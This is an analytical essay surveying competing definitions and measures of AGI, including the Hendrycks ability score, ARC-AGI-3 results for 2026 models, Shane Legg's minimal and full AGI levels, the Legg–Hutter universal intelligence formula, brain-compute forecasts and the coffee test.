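Krakauer found a weaker general factor, at 64% on four benchmarks, among the four models in his sample released after reasoning models arrived, but four models are too few to establish a change. More importantly, his benchmarks covered knowledge, mathematics, science and programming, and none tested lasting memory. If every model scores zero on a memory test, those scores can't correlate with anything. A strong general factor on text benchmarks therefore can't show that a model has the abilities those benchmarks leave out.

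Hendrycks and colleagues avoid the inference by testing the narrow abilities one at a time. This works well for the listed abilities, but it doesn't show that the list is complete. Factor analysis finds abilities in which people differ. If nearly all adults did something equally well, their scores would hardly vary and no factor would appear, even if machines couldn't do it at all.

Todd guesses that scoring 100% on the ten abilities would not be enough for AGI, because some of the abilities they leave out are hard to turn into a benchmark. Picking up an unfinished errand after a week of interruptions might be an example. He lists organising a contractor to decorate a bathroom, and running a vending machine while someone tries to cheat you, among the things early 2026 models did worse than almost all humans.

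In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), most of them at Google DeepMind, draw more widely on psychology and neuroscience. They object that earlier efforts, including the 2025 definition, don't cover all of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people. Their ten faculties include attention, social cognition and metacognition (knowledge of one's own thinking). They propose giving the same unpublished tasks to AI systems and to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, then reporting what share of the sample each system beats on each faculty.

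The examples so far are all invented systems. One of these beats the median person on all ten faculties, which an ordinary person would not do. If the faculties were independent, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on every one. Correlations between faculties make such people more common, but most adults would still fall below the median on at least one.

### Memory with and without tools

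A system can also get around a weakness by using a strength or a tool, which Hendrycks and colleagues call a "capability contortion". A model without lasting memory can reread a long record of earlier work at the start of each session, and one that misremembers facts can look them up. The researchers argue that rereading takes a lot of computation and breaks down over days or weeks. Looking things up helps with public facts, but it doesn't give the model a memory of its own experiences. This is why the memory tests require a new session without external tools.

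Burnell and colleagues prefer to test the whole system, including its built-in tools. Developers often don't disclose how the parts fit together, and testing the bare model would not measure the performance of the system people use. They acknowledge that when a system searches the internet for a historical date, it demonstrates an ability to search but not to remember. To address this, they suggest letting the people in the comparison use the same tools.

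Suppose an agent writes down what it learns each day and reads its notes the next morning. If the examiner treats the notes as an external tool, the agent scores zero for memory storage. If the examiner counts them as part of the system, the agent might earn most of the ten points, and a model like GPT-5 could go from 57% to nearly 67% without any change to the model. Hendrycks and colleagues don't object to added parts in principle, and suggest that a module that keeps adjusting the model might supply the missing memory.

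Notes work well for a phone number or a formatting rule, but less well for a skill that nobody can put into words, or for recognising voices and faces, which the memory tests include. An employer who wants to know what a system can do should test it with its notes, but a researcher looking for what it lacks should test it without them.

### Understanding, bodies and AI research

The score measures how well a system performs but not how it does so. Aguilera Briones adds that the definition leaves out acting on one's own initiative and doesn't specify whether performing well when prompted is enough.

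Knowledge of how people and objects behave carries little weight in the score. Understanding what other people believe is worth two points. In a sample question, Mary picks up a can of crisps that have gone mouldy inside, and the system has to say whether she is likely to know. GPT-5 got both points, but this doesn't show that it could deal with someone trying to cheat it. Judging whether a video is physically possible is one of several tasks that share the four points for visual perception. A system could therefore score above 90% with a poor grasp of how objects move, even though people who hold the human-like definition often consider that knowledge essential.

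Hendrycks and colleagues leave out physical skill because they want to measure the mind, not its sensors or limbs. The theory they started from covers more, since five of the 16 broad abilities on McGrew's list concern touch, smell and movement. If those five counted equally with the original ten and GPT-5 scored zero on all of them, its total would fall from 57% to 38%.

The test doesn't cover AI research, and even a full score would not show that a system could do it, since the single point for planning is given for tasks such as fitting three European cities into a 14-day trip. The paper uses a separate term, "Recursive AI", for a system that can carry out all of AI research and development without people, and says such a system could come before or after AGI.

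A system could also be an excellent AI researcher while failing the tests of rhythm and reaction time. Lasting memory is harder to do without, because a research project can run for months and a researcher must remember what has failed. If notes and long records are good enough for that, AI research could be automated well before any system gets a full score. If they aren't, meeting either the AI-research definition or the human-like one would require the same breakthrough in memory.

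## ARC-AGI-3: general intelligence as learning unfamiliar tasks

A developer who knows which ten abilities a test covers can train a system for each of them. François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, argued in 2019 that skill at tasks known in advance is therefore poor evidence of intelligence, and that a test should measure how efficiently a system learns something new. His proposal led to a series of benchmarks called ARC-AGI. The best AI models scored below 1% on the third, ARC-AGI-3, when it came out in March 2026, but one had scored 99.9% by September.

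### Skill and the ability to acquire it

Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it, and can probably learn other things too. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) argues that this inference fails for machines, because their makers can write knowledge of the game into the program, as IBM's engineers did with Deep Blue, or give the program practically unlimited practice. OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2 trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players, but when OpenAI let the public play against it, people who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it within days.

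Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills over a range of tasks. For a single task, his measure is roughly

$$\frac{\text{skill reached}\times\text{difficulty of generalising}}{\text{prior knowledge}+\text{experience}}$$

Chollet measures the difficulty of generalising by how far a good solution goes beyond what the system knew at the start and what its practice required. He then averages over tasks, giving more weight to the valuable ones.

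Suppose two people learn an unfamiliar card game to the same standard. Both start out knowing as much about cards as ten games would teach them. One then needs ten games of practice and the other needs 90. The first has used 20 games' worth of information and the second 100, so by Chollet's measure the first is five times as intelligent on this task. A program that contains the winning strategy from the start needs no practice, but it scores zero because it doesn't have to generalise.

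Chollet expresses these quantities as lengths of the shortest computer programs that would do certain jobs. There is no general way to calculate those lengths, so the formula is more useful for designing tests than for scoring systems. He doesn't present it as the one true definition of intelligence. One speaker in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about his paper, doubts that what people ordinarily mean by intelligence is just efficient learning, but accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of it. That seems about right, and it is enough reason to test how efficiently systems learn.

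### A game without instructions

Chollet later co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which counts a system as AGI if it can learn everything people can, at least as efficiently. Its first two benchmarks were puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few examples. Developers can prepare a model for such puzzles by having it generate and solve millions of similar ones. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that models appear to have seen many of these puzzles, since Google's Gemini 3 used the benchmark's numbering of colours in its reasoning although the prompt hadn't mentioned the numbering.

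ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 games, and the foundation keeps 110 of them hidden. Each game is played on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, which the player changes by pressing a few keys or clicking on a cell. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. The only prior knowledge they require is the kind people seem to be born with, for example that objects persist and that some things pursue goals. Nobody tells the player the rules or the aim.

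In the game LS20, the player sees a map and, in the lower left corner, a small figure. Pressing an arrow key moves the player across the map and uses up one of a limited number of moves. Stepping on a white plus rotates the figure. The map also has a goal with its own figure, and the level ends if the player walks into the goal while the two figures match. On level 1, one rotation is enough to make them match. Rudakov, Shock and Cowley (2025) point out in *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* that completing the level is the only feedback the player gets. Later levels add new elements, and by level 5 the player has to change the figure's shape and colour as well as rotate it.

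Aioanei, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Guessing Without Momentum*, replayed recordings of the game LS20 and counted the actions. The six people who finished it took 13, 15, 15, 17, 23 and 39 actions on level 1. An AI model compressed to run on one graphics card took between 21 and 46 in four attempts.

To score a level, the foundation counts the actions taken by each person who completed it and uses the middle number as the baseline, or the higher of the middle two if the number of people is even. For those six players the baseline would be 17. An AI's score is the baseline divided by its own number of actions, squared, so an AI that took 33 actions would get $(17/33)^2$, or about 27%. An AI that took ten times the baseline would get 1%. Later levels count for more, so in a game of seven levels the first is worth 1/28 of the total and the last is worth a quarter.

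Neither people nor machines lose points for thinking between moves. The score therefore measures how much experience of the game a player needs, not how much computation goes into each move.

ARC Prize (2026) said at the benchmark's launch that humans score 100%. This means that people can solve every game, since at least two of the ten members of the public who tried each one finished it on their first attempt. A typical person's score is a different measure, and OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

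Finishing a level doesn't prove that a player has understood it. In one attempt that Aioanei and colleagues examined, the model wrongly inferred that it had picked up the white plus, then walked to the goal. The level ended anyway because the figures happened to match, and the model identified its mistake only later. Half of 18 human players turned the figure again before going to the goal. This undid the match and used extra actions, but it let them see again what the plus does. The scoring rule penalises this exploration on level 1 and rewards it only if it saves actions later, which is a good reason to give later levels more weight.

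Much larger models made similar mistakes earlier in 2026. According to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, Anthropic's Opus 4.7 wrongly inferred in another game that a click teleported its character. It still finished the first level, but it kept a version of that theory on the second and never recovered. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 mistook LS20 for the arcade game Breakout. Both models scored under half a percent.

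### Astra with and without its earlier reasoning

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did far better in September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports best scores on 55 hidden games of 62.7% with the standard setup and 99.9% with a setup that kept the model's reasoning between requests. With its reasoning kept and at its highest reasoning setting, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected AI to keep needing more actions than people even after it could solve the games. The median includes only people who completed the level, so Astra was compared with the more successful testers.

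The two setups differ in what they keep from earlier moves. The model receives a new request for each move. In the standard setup, it can read any notes it wrote on earlier moves, but not the private reasoning behind them. The other setup also keeps the reasoning, and condenses the record when it grows too long.

OpenAI had criticised the standard setup in July. The setup discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves as the record grew. The model therefore had to work out the game again each turn. Keeping the reasoning and condensing the record raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize then found a large difference between the two kinds of setup in its own tests of Astra, and it now reports results for both.

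The 99.9% score is the better one to compare with people's, because the human testers could remember what they had been thinking a minute earlier. The 62.7% score is still useful because it measures how well Astra can work from its own notes, which matters on projects too long for it to keep all its reasoning. Depending on the reasoning setting, Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7% with notes alone, and at least 96.7% when it kept its reasoning. Much of the difficulty in the standard setup therefore came from lost memory rather than from the games.

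Not everything added to a model should count as part of it. A team at Duke University built software to help models play the games, which raised the score of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another game. *ARC-AGI-3* treats this as evidence that such scores partly reflect the intelligence of the people who designed the software. A sensible rule would be to count any part that is just as useful for other work. A strategy written for these games doesn't meet that standard, but keeping the model's reasoning does, since OpenAI also keeps it in ChatGPT and in its coding agent.

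Other models have since caught up. ARC Prize's *Results* lists scores from November 2026 of 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2, 99.09% for a version of Google's Gemini 4 and 97.72% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. It gives one score per model and doesn't specify the setup, although its 99.95% for GPT-6 suggests that the reasoning was kept. Many smaller models are still far behind. Claude Haiku 5.5 solves 61.3% of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-2 but scores only 2.82% on the games, so skill at the older puzzles doesn't guarantee much skill at learning a game.

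### What a perfect score leaves open

ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI, and says it made clear at launch that saturating the benchmark would not prove AGI. The benchmark's games have fixed rules and definite endings, and the same action in the same situation always has the same result. ARC Prize's definition of AGI covers any skill a human can acquire, and many of those skills, such as teaching a class or running a business, have none of these properties.

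The score also leaves out prior knowledge, which Chollet's formula divides by along with experience. ARC-AGI-3 counts only actions in the game, but Astra begins its first game after training on far more text than anyone could read. In 2019 Chollet wrote that a test of this kind should not be used on systems with more built-in knowledge than people have. The designers of ARC-AGI-3 try to avoid this problem by making each game unlike existing ones. This limits the value of knowing particular games, but probably not the value of having seen a huge number of puzzles.

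Joscha Bach's objection is about this missing half. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system would be much more compact than a person and would have read far less, yet would learn and reason much better. It also wouldn't need vast computing power to answer the simplest query. Astra needs fewer moves than most people to learn a new game, but only after training that no person could go through.

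People have more experience than Bach's comparison with reading suggests, since even a four-year-old has taken in a vast amount of visual data, as LeCun calculated. A company also has to train a model only once and can then run as many copies as it can afford, so an employer has little reason to care how much the model read. The objection matters more where examples are scarce. A system that needs thousands of examples can learn to program, but it can't learn to handle the first outbreak of a new disease. This is also why some people expect other fields to be automated later than AI research, and a system that learned as Bach describes would shorten the delay.

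### The artificial scientist

Bennett (2025), in *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, makes limited resources part of the definition. He follows the AI researcher Pei Wang, who defines intelligence as adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources. *Artificial Open World for Evaluating AGI* (2022) explains that "insufficient" here means the system has finite memory and processing time, must work in real time, and must remain open to unexpected tasks.

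Bennett considers one system more adaptable than another if it can complete every task the other can and some more. The comparison includes how quickly a system adapts and how much energy it needs. Bennett defines AGI as a system that adapts at least as generally as a human scientist. Such an artificial scientist would have to decide which experiments are worth doing, plan them and carry them out. It would also have to learn what causes what, and judge when to stop exploring and use what it knows.

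Astra would probably compare poorly with people on energy use. Its 99.9% run cost about $340 a game, whereas ARC Prize paid human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. Most of that $13 paid for their time. The energy a brain uses in a 90-minute session would cost less than a cent if bought as electricity. Astra's price also covers much besides electricity, but the difference is so large that the brain is very likely more efficient.

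Bennett also objects that Chollet treats intelligence as a property of software. A program's performance depends on the hardware that runs it and the surroundings in which it acts, so he thinks claims about the program alone are pointless. For example, at its highest reasoning setting, Astra scored 62.7% in one setup and 98.6% in the other.

But his own comparison leaves many cases undecided. Suppose an AI runs better experiments on language models than any scientist but can't look after a cell culture. Neither the AI nor a biologist can do everything the other can, so by his comparison neither is more adaptable.

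### Adaptable without being general

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including LeCun, propose replacing AGI as a goal with "superhuman adaptable intelligence". This is AI that can learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans do, and can also do tasks that humans cannot. They would measure progress by how fast a system adapts to new tasks.

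They reject the word "general" because they think humans are not general at all. Magnus Carlsen is perhaps the best human chess player ever, but he is bad at chess compared with an ordinary modern chess program. They argue that evolution made people good at learning what mattered for survival, and that people overlook everything else because they can't perceive their own blind spots.

Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They argue that a human brain could learn anything a computer could, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has unlimited time or memory, and that within real limits people can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

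Goldfeder and colleagues are right that human abilities are limited, and Chollet had made the same point. People are good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but they do worse than one of the simplest computer methods at finding the longest route. Chollet still calls human abilities general "in a limited sense", which Goldfeder and colleagues consider a contradiction in terms. The contradiction seems harmless. A general hospital doesn't treat every illness, but it is still called general because it treats a much wider range than a specialist hospital such as an eye clinic.

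One difficulty with the proposed replacement, superhuman adaptable intelligence, is that someone has to decide which tasks are important, just as someone has to decide what "most economically valuable work" means in OpenAI's charter. A system that learned everything as well as the best people do, but no better, would not qualify, so a forecaster should expect superhuman adaptable intelligence later than AGI under most other definitions.

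### Research as an unfamiliar problem

The AI-research and human-like definitions of AGI both require adapting to unfamiliar tasks. A researcher works on unsolved problems and has to try things, form a theory, choose a goal and revise the plan, much as a player of ARC-AGI-3 does. Living in the world as people do also means handling unfamiliar situations, such as a new job or a broken boiler. A system that could learn any new task as efficiently as the best human learners could become a good AI researcher and, given a suitable body, a competent member of a household.

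The connection is weaker at lower levels of ability, since a typical person picks up new games easily but can't do AI research. The AI-research definition also doesn't require a system to adapt in every field. A system might handle new machine learning problems because it had trained on thousands of related ones, but still be slow to learn anything else.

Research is also harder to learn from than a game. A move in LS20 takes effect immediately, while an experiment in training a large model can occupy expensive chips for weeks. Astra's near-perfect score is therefore compatible with METR's finding that Anthropic's AI still needed people for the most important parts of model training. ARC Prize is now exploring tests of open-ended innovation and self-improving AI, which would be closer to research.

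## Shane Legg's levels: the typical person, the full human range, and beyond the brain's limits

Shane Legg, the DeepMind co-founder who suggested the name "artificial general intelligence" to Ben Goertzel, distinguishes two levels of AGI and puts superintelligence above both. The lower level covers what an ordinary person can do, such as learning an unfamiliar game, and the higher level adds what an ordinary person can't, such as composing a great symphony or inventing a new theory of physics.

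### Minimal AGI and full AGI

In *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), a December podcast interview from Google DeepMind, Legg defined "minimal AGI" as AI that can do at least "the kinds of cognitive things people can typically do". If the bar were lower, a system could qualify while failing at things we expect of almost anyone, and if it were much higher, many people wouldn't meet it. "Full AGI" can do everything human minds can do, including the work of an Einstein or a Mozart. Legg separates the two because people who can build a machine that matches a typical person may not know how to build one capable of such exceptional work. He places superintelligence far beyond human ability, but has found significant problems with each of his several attempts to define it.

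A minimal AGI must match a typical adult at every cognitive task. The hypothetical system Q is the best AI researcher in the world and beats a typical adult at 95 of 100 computer jobs. It still fails because it can't remember a new filing system overnight, and it would also fail if a typical adult did better at even one of the other five jobs. A company could therefore automate AI research before anyone built a minimal AGI. A full AGI has to be able to do AI research, because some people can.

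Legg would test for minimal AGI in two stages. The system first attempts thousands of tasks for which the examiners know typical human performance, and a single failure disqualifies it. A team then spends a month or more looking for any ordinary mental task that the system can't do, and may inspect its inner workings. The second stage matters because a developer can train a system for a known set of tasks. But the team can still miss rare failures. If a system failed at one ordinary task in 10,000, a team that tried 1,000 at random would have about a 90% chance of finding no failures. A good team would do better by looking where failures seemed likely. Legg claims only that a system that passes both stages is AGI for most practical purposes.

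The AI of December 2025 would not have passed the first stage. Legg said it was weak at tasks such as learning a job over time, judging which of two cars in a picture is bigger when one is further away, and counting the lines that meet at a point in a diagram. He saw no fundamental obstacle to fixing any of these weaknesses.

Full AGI is harder to test. Burnell and colleagues, who include Legg, describe a system that reaches the 99th percentile of a sample of adults on all ten of the mental faculties they list. But a sample of 1,000 adults has only about ten people at that level on each faculty, and probably nobody who could have written Mozart's operas. The researchers accept that no practical sample is likely to capture the full scope of human ability.

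### A forecast that stays at 2028

Legg gave minimal AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2028 and expected full AGI three to six years after that. He repeated the 50% figure to the Financial Times in September 2026, according to 凤凰网's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026). Brockman and Huang had just declared that AGI had arrived, and Legg called such declarations premature.

Fortune (2025) describes 2028 as Legg's longstanding median estimate, which he traces to a 2009 blog post. In a 2011 post, he gave 2028 as the mean date for human-level AGI and 2025 as the most likely date.

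Legg has kept the same date for a long time, but his opinion may still have changed. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 30% chance of arriving before 2026 and a 20% chance of arriving between 2026 and 2028. If 2025 ends without AGI, that 30% is ruled out, and the chance of AGI by 2028 becomes 20/70, or about 29%. To keep the forecast for 2028 at 50%, the forecaster needs evidence that progress is faster than expected. Legg could point to plenty of such evidence. "Minimal AGI" may also be an easier target than the human-level AGI he had in mind in 2011, in which case his date has stayed the same partly because the definition changed.

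His recent work contains more than one definition of AGI. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report that Legg co-wrote, uses "AGI" for a system at the level of the median person on *most* cognitive tasks. Q might pass that test, although it fails Legg's own. In September 2026 Google DeepMind launched the DeepMind Institute, with Legg as one of three directors. Its launch essay, as reported in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026), requires AGI to have *every* mental ability that people have, which is much the same standard that Hassabis sets. That is closer to full AGI, which Legg expects years after 2028.

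Legg said in the interview that people who tell him AGI is 15 or 20 years away often mean something different by the term, and that he sometimes agrees with them about what will happen. Applying his 2028 date to the Institute's definition would create the same confusion.

### Separating performance from generality

The idea of levels goes back to a paper usually known by part of its title, "Levels of AGI". In it, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, again including Legg, rate a system's performance separately from its generality:

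| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging | equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | none |
| Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | none |
| Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue | none |
| Superhuman | better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | none |

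The percentiles refer only to people who have the relevant skill. A system's English writing, for instance, is compared only with that of fluent, literate adults. For specialist work, this makes Competent AGI more demanding than Legg's minimal AGI. A typical person can't read an X-ray, so minimal AGI doesn't have to either, but the 2023 scale would compare a system with people who can. The 2023 scale is more lenient about gaps, since a system needs to reach the level only on most tasks. Morris and colleagues decline to say what share "most" means, but they expect it to be very high, though not 100%, since people are generally intelligent without being good at everything.

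Dividing AGI into levels shows that some apparent disagreements are about labels. Two people could agree about what ChatGPT could do in 2023 and still disagree about whether it was AGI. Agüera y Arcas thinks AGI arrived some years ago, and Morris and colleagues classify the systems he had in mind as Emerging AGI. They place OpenAI's standard, "most economically valuable work", at Exceptional AGI, three levels higher.

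Generality has only two grades, narrow and general. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel criticised this and proposed five grades based on the number and diversity of tasks a system masters. Their criticism has merit, because a system that outperformed 99% of skilled adults at half of all mental tasks and was useless at the rest would be neither narrow nor general.

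### The brain and the data centre

Legg is certain that intelligence doesn't stop at the human level. Evolution had to fit the brain inside a skull and run it on the energy in food, using nerves that carry signals fairly slowly. None of these limits applies to a data centre. He gave these figures for the two, from which the ratios follow:

| | Brain | Data centre | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 20 watts | 200 megawatts | 10 million |
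| Weight | a few pounds | several million pounds | about 1 million |
| Signalling frequency | 100 to 200 hertz | 10 billion hertz | 50 to 100 million |
| Signal speed | 30 metres a second | 300,000 kilometres a second | 10 million |

Signals can cross a computer faster than they cross a brain, even if the computer fills a building. A signal takes about five milliseconds to cross 15 centimetres of brain at 30 metres a second, while light crosses a 300-metre building in a millionth of a second.

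A 200-megawatt data centre uses as much power as ten million brains at 20 watts each. That doesn't mean it can do the thinking of ten million people, because chips are probably less energy-efficient than brains. In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, Joe Carlsmith estimated that $10^{15}$ operations a second would more likely than not be enough to match what a brain does. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, performs about that many and uses 700 watts. Ignoring cooling, 200 megawatts would run about 286,000 of these chips, enough to match about 286,000 brains on Carlsmith's estimate. His plausible range for the brain ran from $10^{13}$ to $10^{17}$ operations a second, which puts the number of brains anywhere from about 3,000 to 29 million.

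Even a correct count of operations wouldn't measure intelligence. An elephant's brain weighs about three times as much as a person's, but people are more intelligent. Legg compares thinking machines to cranes, which can lift more than any person. But engineers know how to turn a bigger motor into more lift, while more computing power produces more intelligence only if someone has a method for using it. Genewein and colleagues point out that a program that tries every possible line of play soon runs out of computing power, even in chess, and that the large gains in search came from better ways of deciding which lines to ignore. They also estimate that each year better hardware multiplies the computing power a dollar buys by 1.5, spending on hardware grows 2.5-fold, and better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result to a third. Together these multiply effective computing power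 by about 11 a year, with better algorithms contributing the most.

More bandwidth might even remove a useful constraint. Genewein and colleagues discuss the computer scientist Neil Lawrence's argument that people form deep, compact models of the world because they can communicate only slowly, and that machines without this bottleneck may never need to develop such models. Machines seem to learn some of our abstractions from human writing, but nobody knows whether they learn enough of them.

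The case for going beyond the human level is stronger if one assumes that minimal AGI already exists, because a company could then speed it up and copy it. Running the system 100 times as fast would let it do a year's thinking in under four days. Each copy would keep everything the original had learned, an advantage that Gubrud noted in 1997. No single copy would be cleverer than the original, but a large, fast organisation of them could probably outperform any individual. Some work would still be slow. For example, an experiment on a living organism can't go faster than the organism's biological processes, unless someone can simulate them accurately.

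### A measure without people in it

In 2007, Legg and his former doctoral supervisor, Marcus Hutter, proposed a way to define intelligence without comparing machines to people. *Universal Intelligence* (2007) starts from the idea that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turns it into a formula:

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V_\mu^\pi$$

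Here $\pi$ is the agent and $\Upsilon(\pi)$ is its intelligence. An environment, $\mu$, is anything that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards, such as a game. $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and whose rewards never add up to more than 1. $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward the agent can expect in $\mu$. $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes $\mu$, so each additional bit halves that environment's weight.

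Suppose there were only two environments, a guessing game that takes 3 bits to describe and chess, which takes 10. (Real descriptions would be much longer.) The guessing game has a weight of 1/8 and chess 1/1,024. A program that plays perfect chess but can't play the guessing game scores about 0.001. A simple learner that earns a reward of 0.8 in the guessing game and nothing in chess scores 0.1, about a hundred times as much. By the same reasoning, Legg and Hutter rank a very basic learning program above Deep Blue.

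The formula doesn't mention people, so the human level is one point on the scale, and Legg and Hutter weren't sure it was very high. They thought some learning algorithms might compare well with the brain over all environments, because the brain is specialised for information from human senses. AIXI, an idealised agent, gets the top score. It considers every environment consistent with what it has seen, favours the simpler ones, and chooses the action with the highest expected future reward.

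Nobody can build AIXI or calculate anyone's exact score. To find the shortest program that describes an environment, you would have to know what all the shorter programs eventually produce, and no general method can tell whether a program will ever finish. The sum also has infinitely many terms. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, looked for a practical test based on the formula, but any such test can only sample the environments.

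The weights are also a problem because a program's length depends on the language it is written in, or more exactly on the reference machine that runs it. Changing the machine can shift $K$ by a fixed number of bits, and a shift of 20 bits changes an environment's weight about a millionfold. Legg and Hutter expected the choice to matter little for highly intelligent agents as long as the reference machine was simple. Bennett objects that a suitable choice can make any software agent optimal. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects the reason for favouring simple environments, which is Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. That principle may be good advice for an agent choosing between explanations, but it is a weak reason to give simple number games far more weight than running a hospital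 ward.

The formula is therefore less useful for ranking real systems than for showing that the idea of intelligence has no natural limit at the human level. It can't show that anyone will find a practical way to exceed that level.

### Forecasts based on the brain

Comparisons between brains and computers have also led to predictions of when machines will match the brain. In 1998 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that matching the human retina's processing would take a billion computer instructions a second. The brain is roughly 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he put the whole brain at $10^{14}$ instructions a second and expected cheap machines to reach that speed in the 2020s. A year later the inventor Ray Kurzweil multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection, which gave $2\times10^{16}$ calculations a second. He expected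 a $1,000 computer to reach that speed by about 2020 and AI to reach the human level by 2029.

Moravec's hardware forecast was good, since by 2022 a graphics card costing about $1,600 could perform roughly $10^{14}$ operations a second. Kurzweil's was much too optimistic, since no $1,000 computer came close to his figure in 2020, but his 2029 date for human-level AI now looks far more reasonable than most of his critics expected. The hardware estimate and the AI date were evidently less closely connected than he thought.

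Legg's forecast grew out of Kurzweil's. He told podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2023 that he had read Kurzweil's book around 2001 and come to believe that computing power and data would both grow exponentially for decades. He reasoned that algorithms able to use more and more of both would therefore become increasingly valuable. This argument doesn't depend on knowing exactly how much computation a brain does, which may be why it has held up better than the hardware estimates.

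In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, built a more careful model that estimated how much computation it would take to *train* a sufficiently capable system, not just to run one. One of her comparisons was with a human upbringing. At $10^{15}$ operations a second, a brain performs about $10^{24}$ operations in its first billion seconds, or about 30 years. Another comparison was with all the computation done by animals' nervous systems during evolution, about $10^{41}$ operations. Cotra gave each a fairly small weight and relied mostly on estimates in between, based on how much data neural networks need.

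Cotra's median date was around 2050, and in 2022 she moved it to 2040. These aren't exactly dates for AGI, because she was forecasting "transformative AI", which would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. They still look late now, given her view in 2026 that AI is dramatically accelerating AI research. The comparison with a human upbringing was too optimistic by itself. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about $2\times10^{25}$ operations, some 20 times Cotra's figure for 30 years of human experience, and GPT-4 scored 27% on the test that Hendrycks and colleagues designed. If Carlsmith's estimate is right, a child learns with far less computation than that, so evolution must have supplied a better learning method or starting point.

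### Growth as a definition or a prediction

Some people define AGI to include the ability to grow past the brain's limits. Gubrud's 1997 definition, which referred to systems that "rival or surpass" the brain, allowed for such growth but didn't require it. Legg treats it as something that will probably happen after AGI, which seems the better choice. People can't enlarge their own brains, so a definition that required such growth would imply that people lack general intelligence. It would also be very hard to apply, because an examiner can't test today what a larger version of a system will do in five years.

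The boundary isn't perfectly sharp, since AI has already passed the brain in some respects. Legg mentions models that speak 150 languages, and Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks. Superintelligence would have to be superhuman at virtually all of them. They require it to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, in a tenth of the time or less. The experts may use only the technology of 2010, since otherwise they could win by building a superintelligence themselves.

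Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to level off near human intelligence, at least if large groups of AI systems count. But they accept that current methods could reach their limits by the end of the decade. Someone who shares that doubt about current methods can still agree with Legg about minimal AGI in 2028, as long as their definition of AGI doesn't include the growth that is supposed to follow it.

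## The coffee test: whether AGI must act in the physical world

Legg's levels cover only mental work, so a system could count as full AGI without being able to do a physical task such as filling a kettle. The best-known test that does require a body is the coffee test. Steve Wozniak, who co-founded Apple, predicted in 2007 that no robot would ever manage to make coffee (Gunz, 2026, *The robot coffee test*). AGI researchers later turned his prediction into the test, which takes place in a stranger's home.

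### What making coffee involves

Foresight Institute's *AGI Roadmap meeting* sets out the rules. The robot starts at the front door of an ordinary house or flat. The householder has agreed to the test but has no connection with the robot's makers and no special knowledge of robots. The robot must knock or ring, explain itself, and enter when invited. It then finds the kitchen, the coffee and the equipment, makes the coffee to the householder's taste, and serves it in another room. It may ask questions, but nobody may help it physically. The proposer guessed that a ten-year-old could do this in the vast majority of homes after a week of practice.

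The robot has to recognise a kettle unlike any it has seen, and work out where to look if there isn't one in sight. It has to pour from an unfamiliar pot into an unfamiliar cup and stop before it overflows. If the coffee jar is empty, it needs another plan. It also has to understand a householder who waves at a cupboard and says the coffee is in there.

A written exam can test whether a system knows how to make coffee, and photographs can partly test whether it recognizes the equipment and ingredients. But an exam doesn't test whether the system can find them, because the examiner has already chosen what to show, or whether it can handle them. It also tests little of the system's ability to recover from mistakes, because a wrong answer to one question doesn't affect the next. ARC-AGI-3 tests search and recovery, but in a simulated environment where every key press registers.

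The proposer thought the test would force developers to build general learners, because anyone who only wanted coffee would find it cheaper to put a coffee machine inside the robot. That argument is weaker now that a company can use recordings from thousands of kitchens to train a robot that only makes coffee. An examiner could prevent this by waiting until the day of the test to choose the chore.

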